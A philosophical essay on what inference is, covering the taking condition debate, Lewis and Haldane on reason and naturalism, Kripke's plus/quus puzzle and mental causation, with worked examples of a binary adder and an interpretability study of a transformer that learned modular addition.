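Perhaps taking the premises to support the conclusion is an intuition rather than a belief, meaning that it just seems so when one thinks about it. In Boghossian's example, there seem to be more whole numbers than even numbers, even to people who have learned that there are not. Nobody has to justify a seeming, so this view avoids the question of how Luke could have justified his belief that the premises support the conclusion without making another inference.

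However, a person can have a seeming, like a belief, without drawing the conclusion. McHugh and Way (2016) make this point in *Against the Taking Condition* and add that intuitions are the wrong thing to blame for bad reasoning. Someone who makes an invalid inference has done something wrong, but someone to whom a false principle seems true has not, especially if she knows that it is false.

Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, nevertheless adopts a version of this view and says that he no longer thinks the regresses are insurmountable. A vivid impression that his premises support his conclusion can lead Luke to take them to support it, so he needs no earlier inference. To explain how the taking then leads Luke to his conclusion, Boghossian compares him with a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to her left and a forehand if it comes to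 her right. Her general intention controls her strokes without her inferring anything about each ball. When people reason too quickly to notice any taking, he thinks it guides them tacitly, as the instructions for a phone still guide someone who has stopped thinking about them.

The tennis player example probably does show that a state with general content can guide behaviour without an inference. But Wright had already asked what follows if this is possible. The player's intention leads to a backhand without her first having to take the intention to support the backhand. If one state can properly lead to another in this way, Luke's belief about the bicycle might lead to his conclusion without the taking. Boghossian could answer that the depressed man shows why the taking is needed. He would then have to explain why a step from a premise to a conclusion needs a taking when a step from a taking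 to a conclusion needs no further one.

### Broome's disposition

John Broome thinks Boghossian gave up on dispositions too soon. In *Comments on Boghossian* (2012), he proposes that following a rule is acting on a disposition with two parts. The person is disposed both to do a certain thing and to have it seem right to her by that rule.

Seeming right, in Broome's sense, includes being open to correction, and it is not a feeling. If someone asks what nine sixes are, you may say "54" without working it out. It seems right to you, but you would change your mind if you checked it, perhaps by taking 6 from 60, and got a different answer. But if someone asks you to pick any number and you say "125", there is nothing to check. Broome admits that processes outside our control determine what seems right to us. He still counts reasoning as something we do, just as signing a letter is something we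 do even though similar processes determine exactly how our fingers move.

This separates Luke from the depressed man rather well. Luke would take back his conclusion if he remembered that Drew had lent the bicycle to someone else. The depressed man may be sure that the world is full of suffering, but if someone told him that this does not follow from his having fun, he would not think he had made a mistake. Broome's account also doesn't require the reasoner to think about reasons. A child who avoids the lines on the pavement is following a rule, and stepping on one seems wrong to her even if she believes she has no reason to avoid them.

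Broome says that when someone reasons in this way, her disposition amounts to implicitly taking the premises to support the conclusion. McHugh and Way reply that he does not explain why. A further difficulty is that a person's premises might cause her to believe something by a strange route, while the step seems right to her for some unrelated reason. Broome presumably wants the two parts of the disposition to work together, but saying how they must would raise the problem of the climber's nerves again.

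### Doing without the condition

McHugh and Way conclude that we should reject the taking condition. They agree that the depressed man does not infer, but whatever distinguishes inference from deviant causation in general should exclude him too. Nobody can infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms, but we should also explain why nobody can directly take the axioms to support it. That explanation would probably also account for why nobody can make the inference, without appealing to taking.

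McHugh and Way spend longest on an argument that Hlobil made prominent in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*. It would be very odd to say, "My horoscope promised great things, so I will pass the test, but my horoscope does not support that conclusion." The taking condition readily explains the oddity, because it implies that the speaker contradicts a belief she must have in order to infer. McHugh and Way think her being irrational by her own lights is enough to explain it. They compare someone who says, "It will rain, but I have no reason to believe so." That is just as odd, but we should not conclude that every belief comes with a second belief that there is reason to hold it, because the second would need a third, and so on.

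McHugh and Way keep the weaker claim that someone who infers is *committed* to her premises supporting her conclusion. It would be irrational for her to deny that they do or to suspend judgement about it, but she need not have thought about it. This seems right, and it fits Luke. But it does not tell us what goes on when someone reasons, which McHugh and Way leave for another occasion.

Wright also drops the condition and replaces it. On his account, Luke infers that Drew is elsewhere if he comes to accept this for the reason that he accepts the premises, and for no other reason. Wright compares this with action. If a woman goes to the kitchen because she wants a beer and believes there is some in the fridge, her desire and belief are her reasons, and she does not also need to think they are good ones. A clever dog can act for reasons without having the concept of a reason.

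Wright admits that he has no account of what it is to act for one reason and not another, a question Davidson could not fully answer, and says that the notion has resisted naturalistic explanation. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, rejects the taking condition on different grounds. He allows that it may be coherent, but argues that it cannot account for all the knowledge we ordinarily think we get by inference.

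### Whether machines can meet the condition

In his 2018 paper, Boghossian excludes machines from the kind of inference that interests him. He wants a notion of inference on which people are responsible for reasoning badly, and he says that when a machine reasons badly, we hold its designers or users responsible, if anyone, and not the machine. This is a reason not to blame a machine, but it leaves open whether the machine's premises lead to its conclusion in the way that Luke's do.

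*What is inference?* quotes Philip Pettit's 2007 argument that robots cannot reason because they cannot ask themselves whether one proposition is consistent with another. Language models now often answer such questions correctly. *Language and Thought* (2025) counts them as reasoners simply because they regularly make fairly good inferences in many domains, and do so in a way that goes beyond memorising. This test would distinguish the schoolboy who worked out a proof from the one who copied it, but a critic like Boghossian would say that it leaves out whether the system takes its premises to support its conclusions.

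*How LLMs Might Think* (2026) grants that the question of what taking involves may seem especially pressing for language models, because taking sounds psychologically sophisticated. But it considers it more urgent that taking is tied to the fact that people can reason well or badly and be held responsible for reasoning badly. It also presents Boghossian's view alongside that of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who hold that a rule built into a system's architecture plays much of the role of taking and guides inferences directly.

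Whichever view is right, a language model cannot escape the regress by writing more. Suppose it writes four lines, "A", "B", "A and B imply Z" and "Z". The third line may help to produce the fourth, but something in the computation still has to take the model from the first three lines to the last. If it had to write another line before every such step, it would never reach Z.

### What makes a step a good one

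Any reasoner, then, has to take some steps without first accepting that they are justified. Lewis cannot object to naturalism merely because it implies that some thoughts simply lead to others, since his own account requires such steps too. He can still ask what makes some of these steps better than others.

One answer is that a step is good if it never leads from truth to falsehood. This favours *modus tollens* over the common fallacy of *denying the antecedent*, in which someone argues that if it rained the streets are wet, it did not rain, and so the streets are dry. The streets could still be wet because a street cleaner had been by. For inferences like Ruth's, the condition would have to be that the step rarely leads to falsehood. But the leap from the axioms of arithmetic to Fermat's Last Theorem never leads from truth to falsehood, and someone who happened to make it would not be justified.

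Wright suggests that following the basic rules is part of what makes someone a thinker. Suppose a woman claimed to believe that Drew would never leave his bicycle by his hiding place and that his bicycle was by the tree, but was always ready to believe that he was hiding behind the tree. We would begin to doubt that she believed the first two things. On this view, anyone who has beliefs must have some tendency to draw the simplest conclusions from them. The suggestion is plausible for *modus tollens*, but Wright acknowledges that it does not explain how people can infer by a fallacious pattern, since nobody has to reason by denying the antecedent to have beliefs.

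It also doesn't help with steps that few people can make. Boghossian mentions the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who found many claims about numbers obvious when others could reach them only by long proofs. If one of these claims simply came to him, we would want to know whether he was often right about such things, and whether he would have thought otherwise if the numbers had been different.

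## The adding machine: how a physical process can follow a rule of logic

An electronic adder carries out the steps of a calculation without first accepting that they are justified. Engineers design the circuit so that its physical behavior follows the rules of addition. Nobody thinks an adder has beliefs, and it is far simpler than a brain or a language model. But engineers understand every part of it, so we can see exactly what a mechanistic account explains and what it leaves out.

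### One sum in a four-bit adder

An adder works on numbers in binary notation, where the columns stand for ones, twos, fours and eights. So 0011 is three (a two and a one) and 0001 is one. The circuit represents each digit as the voltage on a wire. In many circuits, about 5 volts counts as 1 and about 0 volts counts as 0.

The wires run into *gates*, small groups of transistors whose output voltage depends on their input voltages. An adder needs three kinds:

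- The output of an AND gate is high only if both inputs are high.
- The output of an OR gate is high if at least one input is high.
- The output of an XOR gate is high if exactly one input is high.

To add one column, the circuit combines two digits with whatever the column to the right has carried over. Two XOR gates produce the digit to write down, and two AND gates and an OR gate, sharing one of the XOR outputs, produce the carry. A truth table gives the result for all eight combinations:

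| Digit from first number | Digit from second number | Carry in | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Four of these units side by side, each passing its carry to the left, make a four-bit adder. It adds 0011 and 0001 like this:

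1. In the ones column, 1 and 1 with no carry give 0, and the circuit carries 1.
2. In the twos column, 1 and 0 with a carry of 1 give 0, and the circuit carries 1 again.
3. In the fours column, 0 and 0 with a carry of 1 give 1, with nothing to carry.
4. In the eights column, 0 and 0 with no carry give 0.

The output is 0100, which is four.

An engineer can explain which transistors conducted, and why one output wire ended at 5 volts and the other three near zero, without mentioning the numbers the wires represent. Her account is complete, but it doesn't explain why the output is correct, because voltages are neither correct nor incorrect until we read them as numbers. If someone read every row of wires in the opposite direction, with the ones place on the left, the same voltages would mean that the circuit had added 12 and 8 and got 2.

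On the usual reading, we can prove that the adder is right. In every row of the table, *a* + *b* + *c* = *s* + 2*c′*, where *a*, *b* and *c* are the inputs, *s* is the digit written and *c′* is the carry out. If we multiply each column's equation by the column's value (1, 2, 4 or 8) and add up all four, every carry between columns appears once on each side with the same value, so it cancels. This leaves *A* + *B* = *S* + 16*k*, where *A* and *B* are the numbers that went in, *S* is the number that came out and *k* is the carry from the eights column. So the output is the sum whenever nothing carries out of the eights column.

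The proof is a ground-consequent explanation. It includes no facts about transistors, and it would apply equally well to an adder made of pipes and valves. But both explanations use the truth table. The engineer can check each row with a voltmeter, and the mathematician uses the same rows as premises.

### From sums to inferences

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine modelled on a clerk doing calculations with pencil and paper. It reads one symbol at a time from a tape. That symbol and the machine's internal state determine what it writes, which way it moves along the tape and what state it enters next. Each step is simple enough for a physical device, yet Turing argued that such machines could do any calculation a clerk could do by following fixed instructions.

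A machine can draw logical conclusions in the same way, because many valid inferences depend only on the form of the sentences. It might search its memory for a sentence of the form "if P then Q", check whether P also occurs there on its own, and if so print Q. To do this it only has to compare marks. But if the stored sentences "if it rained, the streets are wet" and "it rained" are both true, then the sentence it prints, "the streets are wet", is true as well.

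Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who argued that thinking is computation, thought this explained how one thought could cause another in a way that fits what both are about. A symbol's shape determines what it causes, and with suitable rules, these causal relations match the relations between the symbols' meanings. John Haugeland, who wrote on the philosophy of artificial intelligence, summarized the idea as "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself." The designer arranges the physical transitions so that, under some interpretation, they lead from truths only to truths. This also avoids the Tortoise's regress, since the machine does not need a further premise that its rule is valid.

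But we cannot allow just any interpretation. A rock in the sun passes through many slightly different states in a morning, and we could pair these with the steps of any calculation. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle used arguments of this kind to show that, if we define computation carelessly, nearly everything computes nearly everything. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, therefore require the match to survive interventions. If we change a part of the system, the result must be what the computation would give if we changed the corresponding step. The rock fails this test because we can't use the pairing to work out what would have happened with different numbers. The adder passes because changing one of its parts has the same effect as changing the matching step in the sum. For example, if we hold the carry from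 the ones column low while it adds 3 and 1, the output is 0010, or 2, which is what a child who forgot to carry would get.

Even this requirement excludes less than one might hope. Sutter and others proved in 2025 that a neural network that gives the right answers on a task implements every algorithm for that task, if the match can be as complicated as we like. The proof assumes that the network is large enough and that its layers lose almost no information. Geiger and colleagues accept this result, but say that a match is a good explanation only if it helps us predict what the system will do in new cases. The adder does well by this standard too, since anyone with the truth table and the wiring diagram can predict its answers to sums it has never done.

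### Why Haldane changed his mind

Haldane put his remark about the atoms in his brain, which Lewis quoted, more sharply in 1932. He wrote that if his opinions resulted from chemical processes in his brain, they were "determined by the laws of chemistry, not of logic". The adder shows this is a false choice, because physical laws determine its output and the output is also arithmetically correct. The philosopher of science Karl Popper makes this reply in *A Revised Form of J. B. S. Haldane's Refutation of Materialism*, using a computing machine as a counterexample, before trying to repair Haldane's argument.

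Haldane himself withdrew the argument in a 1954 article, "I Repent an Error". Reppert's *Haldane vs. Haldane* (2023) says that the article responded to the passage Lewis had quoted, and gives Benjamin Fain's summary of it. In that summary, Haldane says that computers obey the laws of physics and also act in full accordance with the laws of logic, and that the brain is comparable to a computer. Fain's summary is second-hand evidence, and Popper, who also mentions the retraction, presents the point about computers as his own. But the summary fits the article's date, because *From Mechanism to Mind*, a paper from about the same time, describes how symbolic logic had enabled calculating machines to carry out trains of reasoning.

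However, Haldane had become a materialist long before. Haldane (1940), in *Why I am a Materialist*, recalls asking what guarantee he had that his thoughts were logical if they depended on physics and chemistry. This question helped push him towards idealism, the view that mind comes before matter. He says books by Engels and Lenin solved his difficulties, with a good deal of help from recent science. For example, a researcher put an electrode on the hearing area of a cat's brain, amplified the current, and could then play the sounds the cat was hearing through a loudspeaker. This might explain how a brain can represent a noise, but it has little to do with whether thoughts are logical, and Reppert is right that the essay does not rebut the original argument.

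So computing machines were probably Haldane's reason for withdrawing the argument in 1954, but they did not make him a materialist. The counterexample already existed when he first made his remark, since the economist William Stanley Jevons had invented a machine for drawing logical conclusions more than half a century earlier, in 1869.

### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in his book *Vision* (1982) that we have to understand an information-processing system at three levels. He introduced them with a cash register:

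- The *computational* level concerns what the machine works out and why that is the right thing to work out. A cash register adds prices because of what we expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should make no difference, and neither should sorting them into two piles and paying for each separately.
- The *algorithmic* level concerns how the machine represents numbers and what steps it takes. It might use binary digits or decimal ones, and it might start on the right and carry.
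- The *implementation* level concerns the physical parts that carry out the steps, such as transistors or toothed wheels.

Someone who asks why the adder's output was four might want to know that three and one make four, that two columns carried, or that certain transistors conducted. None of these answers makes the others unnecessary. Anscombe said much the same about causes and grounds in 1948, but by 1981 she thought nobody had yet explained how they are connected. We can explain the connection for the adder. The voltages carry out the steps, and the proof shows that those steps give the sum.

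This explanation takes for granted that the machine is supposed to add. Nothing in the voltages seems to say so.

### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke supposes that he has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks him for 68 + 57, and he answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" he has always meant *quus*. To quus two numbers is to add them if both are less than 57, and otherwise to answer 5. Every sum Kripke has done fits quus as well as it fits plus. The sceptic asks why, if Kripke wants to use the word as he always has, he should answer 125 and not 5.

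We can look inside a machine. An eight-bit adder turns 01000100 (68) and 00111001 (57) into 01111101 (125). A quus machine would need extra gates to detect numbers of 57 or more, and an engineer could see that this adder has none. We can therefore learn more from the mechanism than from the machine's past answers.

But it tells us what the machine will do, and Kripke was asking what the machine *ought* to do. If a speck of loose solder made an adder give 5 for 68 + 57, we would say that the solder had broken it. Someone who wanted a quus machine could agree with us about every voltage and still say that the solder had mended it.

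An adder with no broken parts raises the same question. Eight binary digits can express numbers only up to 255. If we give the adder 200 and 100, the last column carries, and the eight output wires show 44. Either the machine has added wrongly, or it has correctly done a kind of arithmetic that starts again from zero after 255, as a clock starts again after twelve. This would be a fault in a cash register, but some computer programs rely on it.

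Popper raises a similar difficulty in an imaginary dialogue with a physicalist, who thinks that only physical things exist. Popper asks what standard computers and brains fail to meet when they make mistakes. It cannot be other computers or logic books, because those can be wrong too. The physicalist proposes building a computer and defining the standards of logic as whatever it does, but then we could never say that this computer had broken down. Popper concludes that the standards are abstract and that materialists cannot explain them.

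There are three common replies to the problem of what a machine is supposed to do. One is that *design* settles it, so the right function is the one the designer had in mind. This works well for a cash register, but Kripke would ask what made it true that the designer meant plus. It also doesn't help with brains if naturalism is true and brains have no designer.

Others appeal to *use*. If shopkeepers send back machines that answer 5 and keep the ones that answer 125, that is a reason to call 5 a mistake. Geiger and colleagues consider a similar suggestion about a neural network that matches a simple algorithm except on one input. Strictly, the network implements a more complicated algorithm that includes the exception. But if the larger system around it treats its answer on that input as an error and tends to correct it, it might be better to say that the network implements the simple algorithm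 imperfectly. However, people correct only finitely many answers, and sometimes correct them wrongly.

The appeal to *history* compares a circuit with a heart. Hearts are for pumping blood because pumping blood is why animals with hearts survived. Likewise, an adder is for adding if people kept making adders because the earlier ones gave sums. A sceptic can point out that if the earlier adders were never given a number as large as 57, they gave the quus answers too. But the number 57 does not help explain why they were useful. A shopkeeper's accounts balanced because the totals were the sums of the prices, and adding a special rule for numbers that never came up does not improve this explanation.

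Use and history together seem to settle what ordinary machines are for. Philosophers still disagree about whether use and history can also settle what a person means by "plus", which has to cover infinitely many sums. But this problem doesn't help Lewis, because Kripke's sceptic also asks how any conscious experience or other state of mind could settle the answer to a sum nobody has considered, and he could ask the same about a state of an immaterial soul.

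### The exclusion argument

Even if we know what a machine's states represent, their meaning might have no effect on what it does. Lewis wrote that once a simple explanation completely covers the facts, "no other explanation is in court". *The First Edition of Miracles* (2013) quotes an example in which young people are getting worse at sums, and we discover that schools stopped teaching arithmetic some years ago. We can then ignore anyone who blames Einstein or gangster films.

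The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave the exclusion argument its best-known form. Suppose Ruth's belief that the chair is empty (*M*) causes her belief that her grandfather is ill (*M\**). Brain state *P* underlies *M*, and brain state *P\** underlies *M\**.

1. Ruth has *M\** because her brain is in *P\**, so *M* can cause *M\** only by causing *P\**.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Let *P* be the sufficient physical cause of *P\**.
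3. *M* is not identical to *P*.
4. An event does not have two separate sufficient causes, except in unusual cases such as a man whom two assassins shoot at the same moment.
5. This is not such a case, so *P* causes *P\** and *M* does not.

Kim was attacking the view that mental states depend on physical states without being identical to them. He was not attacking naturalism, and he thought that naturalists could keep mental causes by reducing them to physical ones. Oppy, who thinks that beliefs are brain states, would deny the third step. DePoe could still say that *M* causes *P\** only through its physical properties, not because it is about a chair.

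In his 1992 article "Mental Causation", Stephen Yablo answers with the example of Sophie, a pigeon who has learned to peck at red things. She sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make her peck, but its being red also made a difference, since she would have pecked at a crimson one too. Scarlet is one way of being red, so the two are not separate causes in the way the two assassins are. Yablo says a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, including what the effect needed and nothing more. Being red is proportional to Sophie's peck, while being scarlet is too specific.

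The carry wire from the adder's ones column might be at exactly 4.9 volts. The output would be the same at 4.7 volts, so the proportional cause of the output is that the wire is high. Popper points out that two computers can differ physically as much as we like and both work logically, while a tiny physical difference can stop one of them from working logically. He infers that working logically is not a purely physical property. On Yablo's account, a naturalist can agree that this property isn't any specific arrangement of matter and still say that it has effects through whichever arrangement is present.

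This also shows why Lewis's remark about explanations proves less than he wanted. Einstein and gangster films would be separate causes from the schools, so once we have blamed the schools, we don't need to blame Einstein or the films. Ruth's belief is not separate in that way from the brain state that underlies it.

Another reply comes from *interventionists* such as James Woodward, who hold that one thing causes another if intervening to change the first would change the second. Geiger and colleagues describe a small circuit that takes two shapes and two faces as input. One gate registers whether the shapes are the same, and another whether the faces have the same expression. A final gate outputs yes if both pairs match or neither does. If both pairs match but we force the gate for the faces to register "different", it misrepresents them, and the output changes from yes to no. That is the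 answer the circuit ought to give if the faces really were different. So changing what the gate represents changes the output in a way that makes sense given what it represents.

A critic can reply that we changed a voltage, and that the change in meaning merely accompanied it. The critic is right about meanings that we assign from outside. If we leave the circuit alone and decide that a high voltage will now mean "different", the output stays the same. But what a high voltage at the gate means *for the system* depends on what causes it and on what later gates do in response. We cannot change those facts without rewiring the circuit, which would change its answers in some cases. So content has a causal role to the extent that it consists in such connections. Philosophers who think it consists in something more will not accept that this argument has dealt with meaning itself.

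### Dretske's soprano

A soprano sings a high note and shatters a glass. Her words mean something, but the glass would have broken even if they had meant something else or nothing. Fred Dretske uses this example in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) to show that a meaningful event can have effects that do not depend on its meaning. If beliefs are like the soprano's words, what Ruth believes about the chair does not affect what she thinks next.

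Dretske's answer depends on two kinds of cause. A *triggering* cause makes something happen now, while a *structuring* cause explains why the system responds to that trigger as it does. In a simple thermostat, the triggering cause is a fall in temperature, which bends a metal strip that closes a switch and starts the heating. The structuring cause is the electrician who connected the strip to the heating because its bending indicates the temperature. What the strip indicates helps to explain why it switches on the heating, but only because the electrician understood what its bending indicates.

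In an animal, learning can take the place of the electrician. Suppose a small child burns her hand several times on steaming kettles and then starts pulling it away when she sees steam. A brain state that occurs when steam is present has come to control her hand. If that state had occurred at random, pulling away would not have spared her any burns, and she would not have learned to do it. So the state now moves her hand partly because it indicates a hot kettle. The glass has no comparable history, since the meaning of songs played no part in making it fragile.

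This gives some grounds a causal role. Steam is evidence that a kettle is hot because the two usually go together, and that same connection helped shape the child's brain to move from seeing steam to thinking the kettle is hot. Lewis would say that the child merely expects a burn, because he thought experience could produce only expectations. Even so, the causes here depend on grounds, contrary to his claim that causes operate independently of them.

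One limitation is that the meaning had its effect in the past, when the child learned. When she pulls her hand away today, her nerve cells are enough to move it, and an exact copy of her that came into existence this morning would do the same without having learned anything. Dretske can reply that he set out to explain why her brain connects steam with pulling away, not why her hand moved at that moment. The reply is consistent, but it won't satisfy anyone who wanted the content of a belief to be a triggering cause.

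People also draw conclusions they have had no chance to learn by trial and error. Ruth, for example, may never have known her grandfather to be ill in bed before. Dretske's account would have to explain how she acquired more general ways of thinking, and something like Fodor's rules would have to explain how she applies them to a new case.

Logic is harder still. A child can learn what difference steam makes because it is sometimes absent, but things equal to the same thing are always equal to each other. Even so, the validity of an inference may help to explain why people keep making it, though not how they came to make it in the first place. Someone who denies the antecedent will sometimes draw a false conclusion from true premises, and may notice and stop. Nobody can have this experience with *modus tollens*, because valid inferences have no counterexamples.

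Popper objects to explaining logic by its usefulness. A valid inference always preserves truth but need not preserve usefulness, since any useful theory validly implies that 1 = 1, which is useless. He admits that logic as a whole is useful, but says that physicalists cannot appeal to this because they deny that logic exists beyond what people say and do. They could reply that general habits of inference are useful, that habits are brain states, and that a useful habit may sometimes produce a useless conclusion. This reply explains the habits but not what validity is.

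### Whether machines only borrow reason

An adder follows the laws of arithmetic because people who understood arithmetic designed it. Hasker concludes that a computer is merely an extension of the rationality of its designers and users. He compares it to a television set, which is not an independent source of news. If he is right, computers cannot show that a physical process could reason without a mind behind it.

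An adder owes its existence to people who could reason, but it gives answers that nobody has worked out, while a television set or a printing press only passes on what somebody has already said. The adder's designer supplied the rule but may never have added 68 and 57 herself, so the machine produced that result. Hasker's comparison therefore understates the machine's contribution.

*A Response to Nicholas Tattersall's Critique of Miracles* raises another objection. If we doubted every computer, we could not settle the matter by checking one against another. We would have to use human reason to judge whether their answers were logical. But if brains work like computers, this would only be checking one mechanism against another, without using genuine reason to judge either.

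Comparing the results of different mechanisms is a useful way to check them. If a calculator, an abacus and a child counting pebbles all give the same total, it is probably right, because they are unlikely to share a fault. If they did share one, the comparison could miss it, but an immaterial mind would have the same problem. Someone with such a mind would still have to check her reasoning by doing more reasoning, and she would miss a fault that affected all of it.

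Popper has his physicalist say that natural selection gave us our capacity for reasoning, and that teachers then work on us somewhat as designers work on a computer. Schooling alone would not satisfy Hasker, because teachers can already reason. Natural selection would satisfy him if it could produce this capacity, because it involves no understanding. The adder shows that a physical process can follow a rule, but it doesn't show whether such a process could arise without anyone who understood the rule.

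Trained systems come closer to showing this. Programmers set up a network's training, but they do not have to specify how it does the task. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that learned to compare pairs of objects, as in the example of the shapes and faces. Humans and chimpanzees can do this task, pigeons have not managed it, and some researchers had argued that a neural network could not learn it in a general way. The network did learn it, and it also succeeded with objects that were not in its training. Researchers then found that it worked in the same way as the small circuit, with one comparison for each pair and a final comparison between the results. Training had spread these comparisons over many units, so no separate group of units corresponded to each gate, and the researchers had to look at weighted combinations of the units' values to find the comparisons.

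Nobody had designed that circuit into the network, but the network's standard of correctness still came from people, who had decided which answers were right. The network is therefore somewhere between the thermostat and the child with the kettle. Its internal states acquired their effects because of what they indicated, as the child's did, but the child's burn hurt without anyone having decided that it should.

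If relying on someone else's standard of correctness is enough to show that a system does not reason, the objection also applies to people. A child who is learning arithmetic relies on a teacher to tell her which answers are right, but when she later works out 68 + 57 herself, we do not say that her teacher is doing the sum.

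## Neural networks that add: when the mechanism is known in detail

Engineers can explain every part of an adder because people designed it, but the steps inside a neural network arise in training rather than by design. Anyone can read the resulting weights, but this may not help much. Lucie's bank could list all of SmartCredit's numbers and still be unable to tell her what her credit score was based on.

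Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define *mechanistic interpretability* as the search for causal, step-by-step explanations of a network that experiments could show to be false. They point out that researchers know every number in the network exactly and can change any of them at will. Researchers can still fail to understand the network, just as a biologist could know every reaction in every cell of an animal without understanding the animal.

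An explanation can predict all of a network's answers and still describe the wrong steps. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a tiny network that combines the outputs of six parts and always returns its second input. One part copies that input, and two others together also always produce it. A researcher who looked only at the answers could not tell whether the network relied on the copying part, the other two or all six. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore require each step of an explanation to match what happens at the corresponding stage of the network.

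*Causal abstraction* is a way to test for such a match. The adder has already passed a simple version, since holding a carry wire low had the same effect as forgetting to carry. In Geiger and colleagues' general version, we pair each variable in a simple description with a group of units in the network, and give a rule for translating the units' values into the variable's value. Let *L* be the network, *H* the description, *i* an intervention on the network, ω(*i*) the matching intervention on the description, and τ the translation. The description passes if τ(Run(*L* after *i*)) = Run(*H* after ω(*i*)) for every intervention we allow. That is, we get the same result whether we change the network, run it and translate the outcome, or translate the change and run the description.

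In one example, a unit holds *x* − *y*, or 0 if that is negative, and its neighbour holds *y* − *x*, or 0 if that is negative. The two units hold the same value only when *x* and *y* are equal, so together they correspond to a single variable, "same or different", although neither does so alone. A researcher can test this by recording the two values on one input, inserting them while the network runs on another, and checking whether the output changes as the description predicts.

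### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer, the kind of network that language models use, adds modulo 113. This means starting again from zero after 112, so 60 + 70 gives 17. The network receives a symbol for each number and an equals sign, and scores each of the 113 possible answers. Its answer is the one with the highest score. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums and kept the rest to test it.

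The network learned to place the numbers on a circle and add their angles:

1. It represents each number *a* by the cosine and sine of the angle *wa*. Here *w* = 2π*k*/*P*, where *P* is the modulus and *k* is a whole number called the frequency.
2. It combines the cosines and sines of the two numbers to get those of their sum:
   - cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
   - sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
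3. It gives each candidate answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which it gets from the results of the previous step by a similar identity.
4. It does this for several frequencies and adds up the scores.

We can work through an example by hand with a modulus of 7 and the single frequency *k* = 1. The numbers 0 to 6 then lie about 51.4 degrees apart on the circle. To add 3 and 5, we start with their angles. 3 is at 154.3 degrees, with a cosine of −0.90 and a sine of 0.43, and 5 is at 257.1 degrees, with a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of −0.97. The cosine of the sum is (−0.90 × −0.22) − (0.43 × −0.97), or about 0.62, and the sine is about 0.78. These are the cosine and sine of 51.4 degrees, the angle for 1. We get 1 and not 8 because the two angles add up to more than a full circle.

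Each candidate *c* then scores cos(2π(8 − *c*)/7):

| Candidate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

With 113 numbers on the circle, the gaps are much smaller. At frequency 1, the best wrong answers would score 0.998, so a slight error could put one of them ahead. The network uses five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and each puts the numbers in a different order round the circle. A wrong answer next to the right one at one frequency is usually far from it at another. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

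### How the researchers checked

Nanda and colleagues noticed that values throughout the network rise and fall in regular waves as the input numbers increase. They then looked for the identities. The network has 512 neurons in its middle layer, but the weights that turn their activity into scores rely almost entirely on ten quantities, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. For frequency 14, one of these quantities was 44.6 cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − 43.6 sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*). The identity requires the two multipliers to be equal, and they very nearly are. The exact identities accounted for 93 to 98 per cent of the variation in the ten quantities.

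When the researchers removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, the network did much worse. Its error, already tiny, fell by 70 per cent when they removed everything except those five. When they deleted the ten quantities from the neurons' activity, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

Nanda and colleagues could also find out when the network had started to add. Early in training it got all its practice sums right but did badly on new ones. It suddenly succeeded on new sums too only after about 10,000 rounds of training, a pattern researchers call *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues tested what its answers to the practice sums depended on at each stage. For the first 1,400 rounds the network was memorising, and its results on the practice sums still improved when the five frequencies were removed. Over the next 8,000 rounds, removing them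 did more and more damage, although its performance with the frequencies in place hardly changed.

The network gave the same correct answers to the same sums, first from memory and later by adding angles. The two schoolboys who handed in the same proof differed in much the same way. Their teacher could find out who had understood it by setting a new problem. She would have learned little about this network by setting new sums between rounds 1,400 and 9,400, because the network was still getting them wrong, but the researchers could see the change by intervening.

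### A mechanism that contains a proof

The description of what the network does is also most of a proof that its method is correct. A cosine is never more than 1, and it equals 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. The angle for candidate *c* is 2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*P*, which is a whole number of turns only if *P* divides *k*(*a* + *b* − *c*). Since *P* is prime and does not divide *k*, it must divide *a* + *b* − *c*. The only candidate from 0 to *P* − 1 that satisfies this is the sum of *a* and *b* modulo *P*. Every other candidate scores less than 1 at every frequency, so its total is lower.

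Someone could list this network's weights without mentioning angles, just as an engineer could describe the adder's transistors without mentioning numbers. But the researchers needed the identities to recognise what the network's neurons were doing, and their account of the steps contains nearly everything needed to show why the answers are right.

The proof holds for any frequency that *P* does not divide, so it gives no reason for the network to use 14 rather than 15. The choice may still have a cause. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains, for a simpler network, how the random starting weights determine which frequencies survive training. A complete account of the causes would include those weights, but they do not help justify any of the network's answers.

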